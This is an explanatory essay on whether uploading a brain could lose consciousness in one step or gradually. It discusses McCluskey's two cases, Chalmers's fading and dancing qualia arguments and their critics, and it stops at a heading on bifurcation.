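# Whether Uploading Could Lose Consciousness in One Step or in Millions of Small Ones

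## What could be lost in uploading, and in how many steps

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technique for modeling a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce how it works and behaves. Running a model of a person's brain would produce an upload, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em". No upload exists yet, but people have argued for decades about what uploading might lose. An upload could talk, remember and joke just as the original person did and still lack consciousness, or something else that made the person's life worth living. It could also have these things at first and lose them later, because software is easy to edit and people would have reasons to edit it. Some writers imagine consciousness being fully present until a single change to the system removes it. Others imagine the loss spread over millions of changes, each too small to worry about. Still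 others think that a good enough upload would lose nothing.

Discussions of uploading mostly concern two methods. Scan-and-copy uploading destroys the original brain. Technicians freeze or chemically preserve it, cut it into very thin layers, record the neurons' positions and connections in each layer, and load this information into a computer model. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) reports in *Mind Uploading* that many people believe a method of this sort will be the first to work. In gradual replacement, tiny machines enter a living brain, and each attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and then replaces it. The machines then move on to other neurons until no biological ones remain. Chalmers also describes a nondestructive method, in which a scanner would record a living brain in enough detail to copy it without harming it, though he did not expect such a scanner soon.

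As of December 2026, nobody can do any of this to any animal, and the closest attempts involve flies. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Six months earlier, the startup Eon Systems had used a model built from an older fly map, with about 140,000 neurons, to control a simulated body that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Eon Systems acknowledges in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the team chose by hand how brain activity should move the body. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, with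 almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. That simulation cannot be a copy of one particular mouse, because nobody has mapped the full wiring of a mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

### Consciousness, qualia and why an upload might need them

In this debate, "consciousness" means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. This is narrower than the word's general use, which also covers being awake, paying attention, and knowing that one exists. There is something it is like to be a patient listening to a dentist's drill, but presumably nothing it is like to be the drill. Qualia are the felt qualities of particular experiences, such as how red looks or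 how a headache feels. A mind can lose some or even most of its qualia without losing consciousness. Someone who goes blind, for example, stops having visual qualia but remains conscious.

Even if an upload behaved just like a person, that would not settle whether it was conscious. An accurate model of a human brain should say it is conscious whether or not it feels anything. Chalmers points out that we could predict how a mouse will act from a complete physical description of it, but apparently could not learn what it is like to be the mouse, or whether it is like anything. He borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a neuroscientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, so she does not know what it is like to see red. We also have no "consciousness meter" that could detect consciousness from outside.

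If the upload of a woman who loved music felt nothing, it would play the same records and say that they moved her, without enjoying them. Chalmers thinks that a person who lost the capacity for consciousness would, in an important sense, no longer exist, and that whatever remained would have at best a "zombified existence". (In philosophy, a zombie behaves like a conscious person but has no experience.) This seems right for anyone who wants to upload for their own sake. An unconscious upload might still do valuable things, such as finishing the person's novel or advising their children, but the benefit would go to the readers and the children. On a larger scale, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of a "Disneyland without children", a future full of busy agents that lack whatever would make their existence worth caring about.

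Philosophers disagree about whether silicon could support experience at all. Biological theorists hold that only living systems can be conscious, so every upload would be a zombie. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects inside a system, whatever its material, in which case a sufficiently faithful upload would almost certainly be conscious. Chalmers leans towards the functionalists and defends their conclusion about uploads with an argument from gradual replacement. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs to explain when consciousness would disappear during the replacement, and explanations differ a good deal in how many steps the loss would take.

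### McCluskey's X and his two cases

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, discussed how many steps such a loss might take in a 2017 post called "Ems Evolve". He was responding to readers of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* who feared that competition among uploads would eliminate something valuable. They disagreed about what that was, and McCluskey expected the disagreement to last for quite some time, so he called it X, with qualia, consciousness and fun as possible meanings.

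The placeholder X lets people who disagree about value discuss the same scenario. It also hides the fact that an argument that works for one choice of X can fail for another, since consciousness and fun may well disappear in quite different ways. A person can have slightly less fun this year than last, but philosophers still disagree about whether a person can be slightly less conscious, in the sense of there being slightly less of a fact about what it is like to be them.

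In Case A, X disappears at a single, identifiable step. McCluskey asks his readers to imagine that people have already agreed on what X is and on how to tell whether a given em has it. That is a large assumption. The case also combines two claims, that X disappears at one step and that observers can tell which step it is. Consciousness could end at an exact change without anyone being able to find out which change it was.

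In Case B, X is a collection of many small features of human life that are lost a few at a time. McCluskey imagines a person who gives up one millionth of the features they care about to double the amount of the rest. This sounds like a wonderful trade, and a person who accepts it has good reason to accept the next one.

The simplest measure of a good life is a plain sum, and a million features, each present in the amount 1, total 1,000,000. Each trade gives up one feature and doubles the rest, so the total after one trade is 999,999 × 2, or 1,999,998. After k trades it is (1,000,000 − k) × 2ᵏ, which grows until only two features remain. The trade from two features to one leaves the total unchanged, and only the millionth trade, which gives up the last feature, lowers it, to zero. A person who checked the sum before every trade would therefore see no warning until almost everything was gone.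 McCluskey finds a little consolation in the millionth step, which reduces to Case A because the person would be giving up everything at once, and selfish motives would no longer push them to do it. By then, however, 999,999 features would already be gone.

One objection is that the value of a life is not the sum of the values of its features. Someone who thinks a good life needs both affection and curiosity will not trade the last of their affection for even an enormous amount of curiosity. They would stop making trades before then, provided they noticed in time which feature was next. But the slippery slope remains, because most of the million features are minor, and few people would refuse to give up one of those for a large gain elsewhere.

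McCluskey wrote of his two cases that "neither extreme seems likely", but he analysed them because he thought that extremes would bring out the principles that matter in between. That approach is sensible as long as we remember that the realistic cases are mixtures. An upload's editors might remove a thousand trivial features over a century and then, with the next edit, remove something on which the value of all the others depended. Consciousness is the natural candidate. If a sense of humour is worth having because somebody enjoys the jokes, then an edit that ended experience would also remove the value of the sense of humour, even if the upload could still make jokes.

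McCluskey also distinguishes between losing X in the upload itself, the move from neurons to a computer, and losing it afterwards, when somebody optimises the upload to run faster or more cheaply, or to work harder.

Uploading could lose consciousness because of the change in material, if the biological theorists are right, and then no improvement in scanning would help. It could also lose consciousness because the copy is incomplete. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits the exact strength of each connection, its delay, and the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from other experiments or fit them, and Mineault stresses that nobody had uploaded a fly. Researchers also don't know how much detail is enough.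 *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing a long review of the field, lists gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond) as features that a faithful emulation may or may not need. It proposes testing a model against a real animal on neural activity, behaviour and responses to disturbance, but passing all of these tests would not establish whether the model was conscious.

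An upload that begins with X could also lose it through later optimisation, if someone removes it, probably by accident, while improving something else. An engineer might find that a certain loop of activity uses a tenth of the computing power and contributes nothing measurable to the upload's work, and cut it. If that loop made the upload conscious, the edit would remove X in one step, as in Case A. If it only made old songs sound sad, the upload would lose one small feature, as in Case B. McCluskey expected the first uploads to have X, and he saw little urgency about the later edits because he thought each would make an em only slightly more efficient, which would give the fastest ems time to respond before the altered ones spread.

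Either kind of loss can therefore occur at either point. If a poor scan omitted the effects of hormones, the upload might lose only a few shades of mood, which would be a small piecemeal loss at the moment of uploading.

### Three shapes of loss

When McCluskey introduces Case A, he calls X a single feature, meaning that one step would be enough to remove it. This definition conflates how many features X consists of with how many steps it takes to lose them. A single feature could also weaken gradually. Such a feature would fit neither of his cases, because it is one feature, as in Case A, but is lost in many steps, as in Case B.

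The differences are easier to see in a replacement series, a line of systems numbered from 0 to N. System 0 is a living brain, system N is made entirely of silicon, and each system differs from the one before it by one small part. If each part is a neuron, N is about 86 billion. The amount of X in each system is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the full amount).

If X is all-or-nothing, the amount stays at 1 up to some system in the line and is 0 from the next system onwards. The usual example is the bare fact that there is something it is like to be the system. A system that feels even a faint, confused ache is conscious, so it is hard to say what would count as half of that fact. Somewhere in the line, a conscious system would therefore sit next to one with no consciousness at all, although the two are alike except for one neuron among 86 billion.

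If X fades, each system in the series has a little less of the same feature than the one before, and the amount passes through the values between 1 and 0. Chalmers gives the example of colour experience that shrinks from its normal range to black and white. A ripe tomato looks washed-out pink to a system near the middle of the series, and grey after a few billion more neurons have been replaced.

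If X is a bundle, we can't describe a system with a single number and have to list which of the million features it has. McCluskey's example is a person who hands navigation over to a GPS today and blog writing to an AI tomorrow, until it becomes hard to say how much of the person remains. He connects this with one of Bostrom's scenarios, about minds that outsource themselves away. The person who has stopped navigating has lost that ability but may keep the rest, including writing, at full strength.

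Plotting the total number of entries on the list would give a gently falling line, just like the line for a fading feature, so a bundle of features can be mistaken for a single feature that fades. A system in the middle of the series shows the difference. If X is all-or-nothing, that system either has it fully or lacks it. If X fades, the system has a dim version of it. If X is a bundle, the system has half the features in full and lacks the rest, and it matters a great deal which half it has.

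Even careful writers can fail to distinguish gradual fading from the loss of separate kinds of experience. Chalmers uses the heading of gradual fading both for colours that turn to black and white and for a system that keeps its visual experience but has lost its auditory experience. The second case involves two kinds of experience, each of which may disappear all at once. The difference matters little for his purposes, since he wants to know whether a system could undergo any large change in experience without noticing. It matters more for someone trying to prevent the loss. They could in principle set a threshold for a single fading quantity, but to protect several kinds of experience they would need a list of them, which nobody has written.

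Some of the million features in a bundle will vanish all at once, while others will dwindle. Consciousness could be one of those features, or it could be the condition for the others having any value, in which case jokes that nobody enjoys would have none. So it is consistent to believe that we would lose most of what we value bit by bit but lose consciousness in one step.

### The speed of the procedure is a separate matter

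"Gradual" and "sudden" can describe either how consciousness disappears or how long the procedure takes, and people confuse the two. A slow procedure doesn't necessarily cause a slow loss, nor does it guarantee that nothing is lost. A year-long replacement could leave the mind normal through the first 40 billion neurons, then remove consciousness completely with the next one. A scan that captured the whole brain at once could produce an upload that had lost only its sense of smell.

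Even gradual replacement would have to be fast to finish in a reasonable time. Wiley and Koene (2016) calculate in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that machines working around the clock would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days, or a million every second to finish in one day. At one neuron per second, the job would take about 2,700 years. So if consciousness depended on one crucial neuron, then even in the 100-day version the step that ended it would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, too little time for anyone to notice a problem and stop.

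Wiley and Koene use these figures to argue against the common opinion that a person survives gradual replacement but dies in scan-and-copy, even if both procedures work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical atom for atom. They place a third procedure, instantaneous replacement, between the two. In this procedure, a device beside each neuron learns what that neuron does, and then a master switch makes all the devices take over at once.

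Wiley and Koene first compare the switch with scan-and-copy. Both change the whole brain at once, and the main difference is distance. In the switch, a device about ten to a hundred microns away takes over each neuron's function, while in a scan, a machine across the room does. They see no reason why a person should survive a move of microns but not one of metres.

Wiley and Koene then compare instantaneous replacement with slow replacement, which differs only in speed. Suppose that the person survives slow replacement but not instantaneous replacement. Survival must then depend on the rate, either with a sharp cutoff or by degrees. If there is a sharp cutoff, a patient survives at one rate and dies at a slightly faster one, although the surgeons finish with the same brain in both cases. If survival comes in degrees, two brains that match in every atom contain different shares of the original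 person, perhaps 30 per cent in one and 80 per cent in the other, because one operation took longer. Wiley and Koene find both options arbitrary. They conclude that speed makes no difference, so gradual replacement and scan-and-copy deserve the same verdict. They think the person survives both.

This argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which someone removes one grain of sand at a time, never seems to turn the heap into a non-heap, and ends by calling a single grain a heap. The argument may prove no more about brains than the paradox does about sand. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone already agrees that a heap and a single grain differ, and the only puzzle is where the difference begins. With uploading procedures that produce identical results, it is disputed whether the two ends of the series differ at all. The reply is fair, but it works only against opponents who have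 no independent reason to think that the ends differ.

Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* gives a reason why a person might reasonably accept gradual replacement but refuse scan-and-copy. The speed of replacement seems to matter even for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but if a mechanic scrapped every part overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, the customer would get a different car. Weber thinks speed matters only as a sign of what he calls immanent causation, the way an object's earlier states bring about its own later states. When parts change slowly, the old and new parts work together for a time, so the object's earlier states help produce its later ones. When everything changes at once, very little of the later object's condition comes from the earlier object in this way.

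Weber's point has some force against Wiley and Koene on survival, but much less on consciousness. Whether a car is mine depends on its history, while whether its engine works depends only on its present state. Most theories treat consciousness like the working engine, as something that depends on a system's present material, its present organisation, or both. If any of them is correct, two artificial brains that are the same in every atom and are doing the same things are equally conscious, even if one took 100 days to install and the other took an instant. The argument from replacement rates is therefore stronger when applied to consciousness than to survival, although it was made about survival.

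Wiley and Koene's argument has two limits here. First, they stipulate that every procedure ends with the same physical object, a network of artificial neurons. A real scan-and-copy upload might well be a program running on a fairly conventional computer. Someone who thinks hardware matters to consciousness could then judge the two methods differently because of the hardware, not the speed. Second, they compare procedures that replace every neuron at different speeds, whereas a replacement series compares brains with different numbers of artificial neurons. So even if speed is irrelevant, we can't infer whether the brain with 40 billion artificial neurons is as conscious as the brain with none.

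Whether a person survives uploading is a question about personal identity, which Chalmers separates from the question of whether the upload is conscious. He imagines a nondestructive scan of a man called Dave that produces a digital copy, DigiDave, and leaves the original, BioDave, unharmed. DigiDave may be as conscious as anyone, but it is still natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is somebody new. That outcome would satisfy someone who feared only the loss of consciousness, but someone who wanted to live on as an upload would also have to ask whether the upload would be them. Chalmers is fairly confident that uploads can be conscious, but he is unsure enough about survival that he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to make one.

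## The view that nothing is lost: Chalmers's gradual replacement argument

Chalmers's main reason for thinking that uploads can be conscious is an argument about replacing a brain neuron by neuron. Other philosophers had already imagined such a replacement by 1980. Chalmers used it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) to defend organizational invariance, the principle that two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. If he is right, an upload that copied the brain's organization closely enough would lose no experience, either in one step or in millions of small ones.

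Before this argument, the two sides relied mostly on intuition. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organising itself to do what the neurons of a brain do, and found it bizarre that a group mind would result. The philosopher John Searle thought the same about water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. A feeling of strangeness alone gives neither side much reason to change its view, so Chalmers looked for a case in which denying consciousness to the silicon system has consequences that are hard to accept.

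### What it takes to have the same organization

A functional organization, in Chalmers's sense, consists of a number of components, a set of possible states for each one, and rules for how the states change. If sᵢ(t) is the state of component i at time t, each rule has the form

sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), input(t)),

and similar rules fix the outputs. The description leaves out what the components are. Take a staircase lamp with one switch upstairs and one downstairs, which shines when exactly one of the switches is up. A plumber could build a fountain with two valves that runs when exactly one valve is up, and it would have the same organization as the lamp. Two systems are functional isomorphs if their components and states match, the same rules govern both, and both are in matching states at the time. Without the last condition, a man would count as an isomorph of his sleeping twin.

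A brain has many such organizations, depending on how finely we divide it. A description with only two components, the left and right hemispheres, would tell us very little about what the person will do. Chalmers requires a description detailed enough to determine all of a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, including what it would say in conversations that never take place. He thinks single neurons are probably a fine enough level, and that a coarser one might also work.

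### From Dave to Robot

Chalmers assumes, with the biological theorists, that silicon cannot support experience, in order to show that this has implausible consequences. If the assumption is true, there could be a system, which he calls Robot, that has exactly the same organization as a conscious man, Dave, but feels nothing.

Surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that responds to the same signals in the same way, using tiny converters to turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Then they replace the neuron next to it. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeons remove the converters between them. They continue until biochemistry remains only at the edges of the silicon region, and eventually none remains. If glial cells turn out to matter, the surgeons replace those too. Every system in this replacement series has Dave's organization,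 so each behaves as he would.

In Chalmers's example, Dave is at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the shouting crowd, smells junk food and has a throbbing headache. Robot, in the same seat, cheers at the same moments and complains about the same headache, but experiences nothing. Dave's experience must therefore disappear somewhere along the series. Chalmers sees two ways this could happen, either suddenly between one system and the next or by fading.

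If consciousness disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron ends a whole field of experience. Surgeons who knew which neuron it was could switch between it and its chip, turning the man's experience off and on while he went on talking about the game. Chalmers also objects that any particular point for the break would be arbitrary (why after 50 per cent of the neurons and not 25?), and that the laws of nature would have to contain a brute discontinuity unlike any that physicists have found. He points out that even when a small difference in cause has a huge effect, the effect still depends continuously on the cause, so an intermediate cause would have an intermediate effect.

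It also doesn't help to suppose that one component is especially important. In his later discussion of uploading, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing such a component's ten or more subcomponents one at a time. Experience then either fades over these replacements or vanishes with one of them, in which case the surgeons can divide that subcomponent and replace its parts in the same way. If they keep dividing, either experience fades at some stage or replacing a single tiny part eliminates it.

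Some critics find sudden disappearance less outlandish. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, gives the example of a vase hanging from a rope that is cut one fibre at a time. At some point the rope fails and the vase smashes. Chalmers could reply that the vase passes through every height as it falls, but a person who looked only after each cut would see a whole vase and then a broken one. The on-and-off switching is also less absurd than it sounds. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, cites evidence that ordinary experience may come in separate frames, with gaps that we would not notice because we would not be conscious during them. Sebastián and Martínez have challenged this half of the dilemma in more depth, but most critics have focused on the other half.

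### Joe

If experience fades, somewhere around the middle of the series there is a system that Chalmers calls Joe. Joe is conscious, but he sees faint pink where Dave sees bright red, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels Dave's headache as a mild twinge. Because he has Dave's organization, he still raves about the bright uniforms. He claims to see different shades of red that look the same to him, and he may complain about noise that he barely hears. If making a judgment means processing information in a certain way, Joe sincerely judges that what he says is true. He is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and he can't correct these mistakes by paying closer attention.

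Chalmers can tolerate such errors in Robot, since there would be nobody inside to be wrong. Joe is harder to accept because he is conscious and perfectly rational. Chalmers argues that in every case we know of, conscious beings with the necessary concepts can judge their own experience reasonably well unless they are distracted or irrational. When experience fades in everyday life, something else changes with it. A woman falling asleep doesn't believe she is wide awake. A dog has poorer colour experience than a person and is also worse at telling colours apart. But Joe can still sort the uniforms by shade exactly as well as Dave can. Searle suggested that the patient might notice the loss and be unable to say so. Chalmers replies that such thoughts would depend on some process in the brain, and every process is the same as before.

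Joe could also be an advocate of integrated information theory, like the patient in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Some of the theory's leading defenders are committed to saying that consciousness fades during a digital replacement. After the operation the patient insists that he is conscious, as he would have before it, but if his theory is correct, he should not believe his own claim.

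Chalmers concludes that experience does not fade. Joe sees the same red as Dave, and so does Robot. He calls this a plausibility argument and says that it falls short of proof. Its force is easiest to see with numbers. If Robot can exist but has no experience, then experience either disappeared suddenly or faded, so the probability of an unconscious Robot can't exceed the probabilities of those two outcomes added together. Someone who gives 5 per cent to sudden disappearance and 15 per cent to a person like Joe should give at most 20 per cent to an unconscious Robot. A biological theorist who started at 60 per cent has to come down, or else go back and raise one of the other numbers. (Mogensen rejects the sum, because he thinks it could be indeterminate whether the systems in the middle are conscious.)

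Chalmers's argument resembles the paradox of the heap, but it doesn't assume that replacing one neuron never turns a conscious system into an unconscious one. A heap-style argument would need that premise to get from Dave being conscious to Robot being conscious. Chalmers allows for the sake of argument that consciousness might dwindle to nothing, as a heap does, and rejects the idea only because of what it would imply about Joe. So the case against fading depends almost entirely on whether a being like Joe is plausible.

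### A switch in the head

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Dave sees red, and Joe's case does not rule this out. A system in the middle of the series might see purple, as vividly as Dave sees red and with as many distinct shades. It would call the colour "red", as it always had, and would not be badly wrong about anything. Chalmers therefore needs another argument, in which one person undergoes the change.

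If we check the series each time another tenth of the brain is replaced, we get from red to blue in ten steps. Ten changes that are each too small to notice can't add up to that difference, so at least one pair of neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their parts. In the thought experiment, surgeons then install the silicon version of that tenth in the first system as a backup, with a switch that determines whether the neurons or the chips drive the rest of the brain.

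When somebody flips the switch, the man's experience of the apple on his desk changes from red to blue, or at least to a noticeably different colour, and it changes back when they flip the switch again. He notices no change, even if he stares at the apple the whole time, because the rest of his brain receives the same signals either way. Chalmers calls these dancing qualia and finds them far harder to accept than the case of Joe. The switch can also be used to argue against the claim that Robot has no experience, except that the apple would then alternate between vivid and dull.

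If dancing qualia are possible, Chalmers adds, our experiences of colour may already be changing without our noticing. The molecules in a brain change constantly while its neurons go on doing the same jobs, and our experiences might change too if they depended on those molecular details. We dismiss the idea because we assume that we would notice, but anyone who accepts that dancing qualia are possible has given up that assumption.

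Chalmers acknowledges some loopholes, including one that is important for uploads. A circuit that runs a thousand times faster than neurons can't take over from them in the middle of a thought, so the switch can't directly compare a brain with a fast upload. He answers that we can run the comparison on a slowed-down version. The only remaining possibility is that speed itself alters the quality of experience, which he thinks would be arbitrary. He also admits that the switch could not rule out a very slight change, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red.

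Aides objects on different grounds. If the brain is partly random, the neurons and the backup will drift into different states, and rapid switching will produce a mixture of signals that neither could have produced alone. He compares this to a video that alternates between frames of two slightly different videos, which a viewer may easily see is wrong. The man might therefore notice something, but it would be the jumbled signals, and he would notice them just as much if the backup were made of ordinary neurons. The objection therefore doesn't support the view that silicon changes the colours he experiences.

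In 1995 Chalmers found the dancing argument more convincing than the fading argument. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger. Both arguments depend on the claim that a rational person could not be so badly wrong about their own experience.

### Whether Joe could be that wrong

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that Chalmers has not justified this claim. Anyone who already trusts Robot when it says that it sees bright red doesn't need the argument, so its intended audience is people who think Robot might be wrong. These people have similar grounds to doubt Joe, who says the same thing because of the same processing and already has much of the same hardware. They could extend their trust in Dave down the series to Joe, or extend their doubts about Robot up to him. Chalmers needs a reason to prefer the first,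 and the fact that normal people introspect reliably isn't one.

This also undermines the sum above, because a person who seriously suspects that Robot is unconscious should not have put Joe at 15 per cent.

Schwitzgebel then explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. Suppose, to simplify, that one part of the brain introspects by sending queries to the visual areas and reading the replies. Surgeons replace the visual areas with silicon that has no red experience but sends back the signal that used to accompany one. The introspecting part then produces the judgment "I see red", as it always has when that signal arrives. Similarly, someone with excellent eyesight will call a red tree green if a device between them and the tree converts all the red light to green. Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection is unlikely to be this simple, but he thinks it is up to Chalmers to show that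 a more complicated version would avoid the problem. He does not object to Chalmers's conclusion, and he supports a similar one on the grounds that if only a few of the intelligent species that probably exist had the right material for consciousness, humans would have to be very lucky to be among them.

Chalmers says that nothing is wrong with Joe, whose mind works as well as Dave's because the two are isomorphs. According to Mogensen, Block objects that the processes Joe uses for introspection are completely misfiring, and that it is natural to call this a pathology. Chalmers can insist that Joe is healthy because he has the same organization as a healthy man, but that assumes a mind's health depends only on its organization, which begs the question against anyone who thinks material matters. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis, although he wouldn't be surprised if someone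 found one, because something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case.

Some real patients are about as wrong about their own experience as Joe is. People with Anton syndrome have lost their sight, usually through damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but deny that they are blind. They may describe objects that aren't there and blame the lighting when they walk into a table. Chalmers, who calls the condition blindness denial, accepts that these patients probably have no visual experience although they believe they do. But he replies that their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, and that a person in such a state might just as well believe that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, makes up no stories and reasons as well as Dave does.

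This is a fair reply to the suggestion that Anton syndrome is a real example of Joe's condition, because the patients' mistakes show up in their behavior and Joe's never would. But the syndrome establishes that a conscious person can be wrong about an entire sense, so Chalmers has to maintain that errors this large require a kind of damage that Joe lacks, which Block disputes. It is also uncertain what the patients experience. Some may mistake vivid mental images for sight, in which case they are right that they have visual experiences but wrong about their source.

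Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, considers Anton syndrome together with zombies. She starts from disjunctivism about perception, which holds that seeing something and hallucinating it are substantially different, however alike they seem. If introspection is similar, Dave's remark that he sees bright red could report an observation of his experience, while Joe's identical remark reports no such observation. Schwitzgebel also leaves room for this, since he thinks Robot's reports might not count as introspection at all. In that case, even if Dave's introspection were infallible, we could not infer anything about Joe.

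Another difficulty, raised on the blog Vacchablogga, is that everyone whose introspection we have been able to assess has a brain made of ordinary human material. If these people are reliable, their reliability fits Chalmers's rule that unimpaired rational beings are never systematically wrong about their experience, but it equally fits a narrower rule that covers only beings made of that material. Surgery would not show which rule is right. Chalmers predicts that with the switch installed in his own head, he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced of his view, but someone who expects his colours to dance predicts the same report.

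Vacchablogga does find a use for Chalmers's rule. If rational people could be so wrong about their experience, perhaps we are too, and then we could hardly develop a theory of consciousness. So theorists may have to assume the rule to make progress. But that doesn't make it safe for someone deciding whether to upload to rely on it. Researchers may reasonably make an untested assumption about how a drug works if they can't develop it otherwise, but patients still shouldn't take the drug until somebody has checked that it is safe.

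Chalmers expects partial uploading to convince most people that uploads are conscious. He thinks that once people have friends and relatives who behave normally with partly silicon brains, calling them zombies will seem like calling people of another ethnicity zombies. He is probably right about what people would believe. But the friends and relatives would behave the same way if their experience had faded, so public confidence would grow just as fast if it were mistaken.

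The objections seriously weaken the argument as a way to persuade doubters. Joe's strangeness should still count as some evidence against theories that allow him, because a theory on which experience and judgment always match is simpler than one on which they stop matching at some ratio of silicon to neurons. But as Vacchablogga observes, anyone who relies on simplicity can argue for functionalism directly, without the replacement thought experiment. The argument is better at showing what biological theorists must accept. If silicon isomorphs are possible, these theorists have to accept either that consciousness can disappear suddenly or that there can be people like Joe, unless they can show that some systems in the series have no definite status.

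### What the argument covers

Chalmers's conclusion covers only what can happen under the actual laws of nature. He grants that an unconscious Robot is conceivable, just as a world without relativity is. He calls his position nonreductive functionalism, on which the right organization always brings experience with it, but experience may still be something more than organization. This limit need not worry anyone considering uploading, since uploading would happen under the actual laws.

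The restriction to functional isomorphs is much more important. The principle implies that a silicon system with a conscious brain's organization would also have the brain's experiences, but not that any silicon system could have that organization. Mogensen notes that the principle is consistent with a hypothesis he associates with the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, that only neurons, glia and similar cells could make up an isomorph of a conscious brain.

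That hypothesis isn't far-fetched. Neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through membranes and affects cells they aren't directly connected to. They also respond to temperature, nearby electric fields and the supply of oxygen. If enough of this matters to how a brain works, a chip would have to do all of it too, and might then have to be very like a neuron. Chalmers replies that the principle would still be true, but there would be no silicon isomorphs for it to apply to. He says the same about the possibility that neurons do something no computer can calculate, though he sees little evidence for it. The reply is correct, but in either case the principle would give no assurance that a silicon upload would be conscious.

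Block has more recently argued that consciousness may depend on the processes underlying the brain's computations. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing him on the podcast Mindscape, points out that an abacus and a pocket calculator can do the same calculation by different processes, and that for Block, how a system computes may matter as well as what it computes. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about Block's latest paper, explains that he distinguishes the computational roles in a brain from the biological processes that fill them. Chalmers could answer that if such a process affects how the brain functions, a fine-grained enough isomorph will reproduce that effect, and if it doesn't, replacing it raises the case of Joe again. This would not persuade Block, because he thinks Joe's introspection is broken.

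Block's view leaves engineers with the problem of working out which processes to preserve. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) complains that it is not always clear which property of living things computers are supposed to lack, or why that property should matter.

A conventional computer has far fewer processors than a brain has neurons. To cover uploads that run on one, Chalmers's argument needs a longer series of replacements than swapping neurons for chips. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. Fewer and fewer people then do the work, keeping written records of the neurons they look after, until one person is updating the whole brain on paper. If the pattern of causes survives all this, Chalmers thinks the experience does too, and that it belongs to the system and not to the person doing the paperwork. Some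 readers will take this as a surprising discovery about consciousness, and others as a sign that the argument went wrong earlier.

Existing emulations, such as Eon Systems' fly, leave out far too much to be isomorphs. Passing behavioural tests would not prove that an upload is an isomorph either. It could match the original through a year of conversation and still differ in how it would react to a future bereavement, and the principle doesn't apply if there is any such difference. But a system the principle doesn't apply to may still be conscious. Dave is not an isomorph of his sister, or of himself at ten, and all of them have experiences. If Chalmers is right, a perfect copy of Dave would have Dave's experiences, but we can't infer anything from this about a copy that is 99 per cent accurate.

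### If Chalmers is right

Chalmers compares consciousness to being a computer, which depends only on organization. A simulated computer is therefore a computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on more than organization. If consciousness also depends only on organization, a faithful emulation will keep it, and the change from neurons to silicon is harmless in itself. The danger then comes from inaccurate copying and from what people do to the upload afterwards. Moving an upload to new hardware would be safe as long as every component followed the same rules as before. Cutting out a loop of activity to save computing power might not be safe, even if the upload still worked perfectly, because the cut would change its organization.

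Some edits are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer replaces an upload's whole visual system with a compact program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. This completely changes the organization at the level of neurons but preserves it at the level of a few large modules, and Chalmers allows that a level coarser than neurons might be enough. His argument about Joe may also seem to apply, because the rest of the upload would still praise the colours. But his case against sudden disappearance relied on the steps being tiny. If all visual experience vanished when the engineer deleted billions of simulated neurons at once, nobody would need a strange new law of nature to explain it. Chalmers's argument therefore offers more reassurance about the original copying, where engineers try to keep every neuron's rule, than about later optimisation, where they try to do the same work with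 fewer parts.

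## The view that consciousness could end at a single step

Chalmers rejects sudden disappearance partly because he thinks it would need a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature. But smooth laws can have abrupt effects. If a man in a canoe leans over the side a centimetre at a time, the canoe tilts slightly more each time until one more centimetre capsizes it, and sitting up straight again won't right it. The same physical laws explain both the gradual tilting and the capsize.

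In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, Sebastián and Martínez (2024) argue that Chalmers overlooked this possibility. They agree that when smooth equations connect a cause to an effect, a tiny change in the cause makes only a tiny difference at the next instant. But many systems spend most of their time in or near a stable state, so we usually care more about where a system settles. A tiny change can remove a stable state, and the system then has to move to another, which may be far away. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation.

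### A tipping point in a smooth equation

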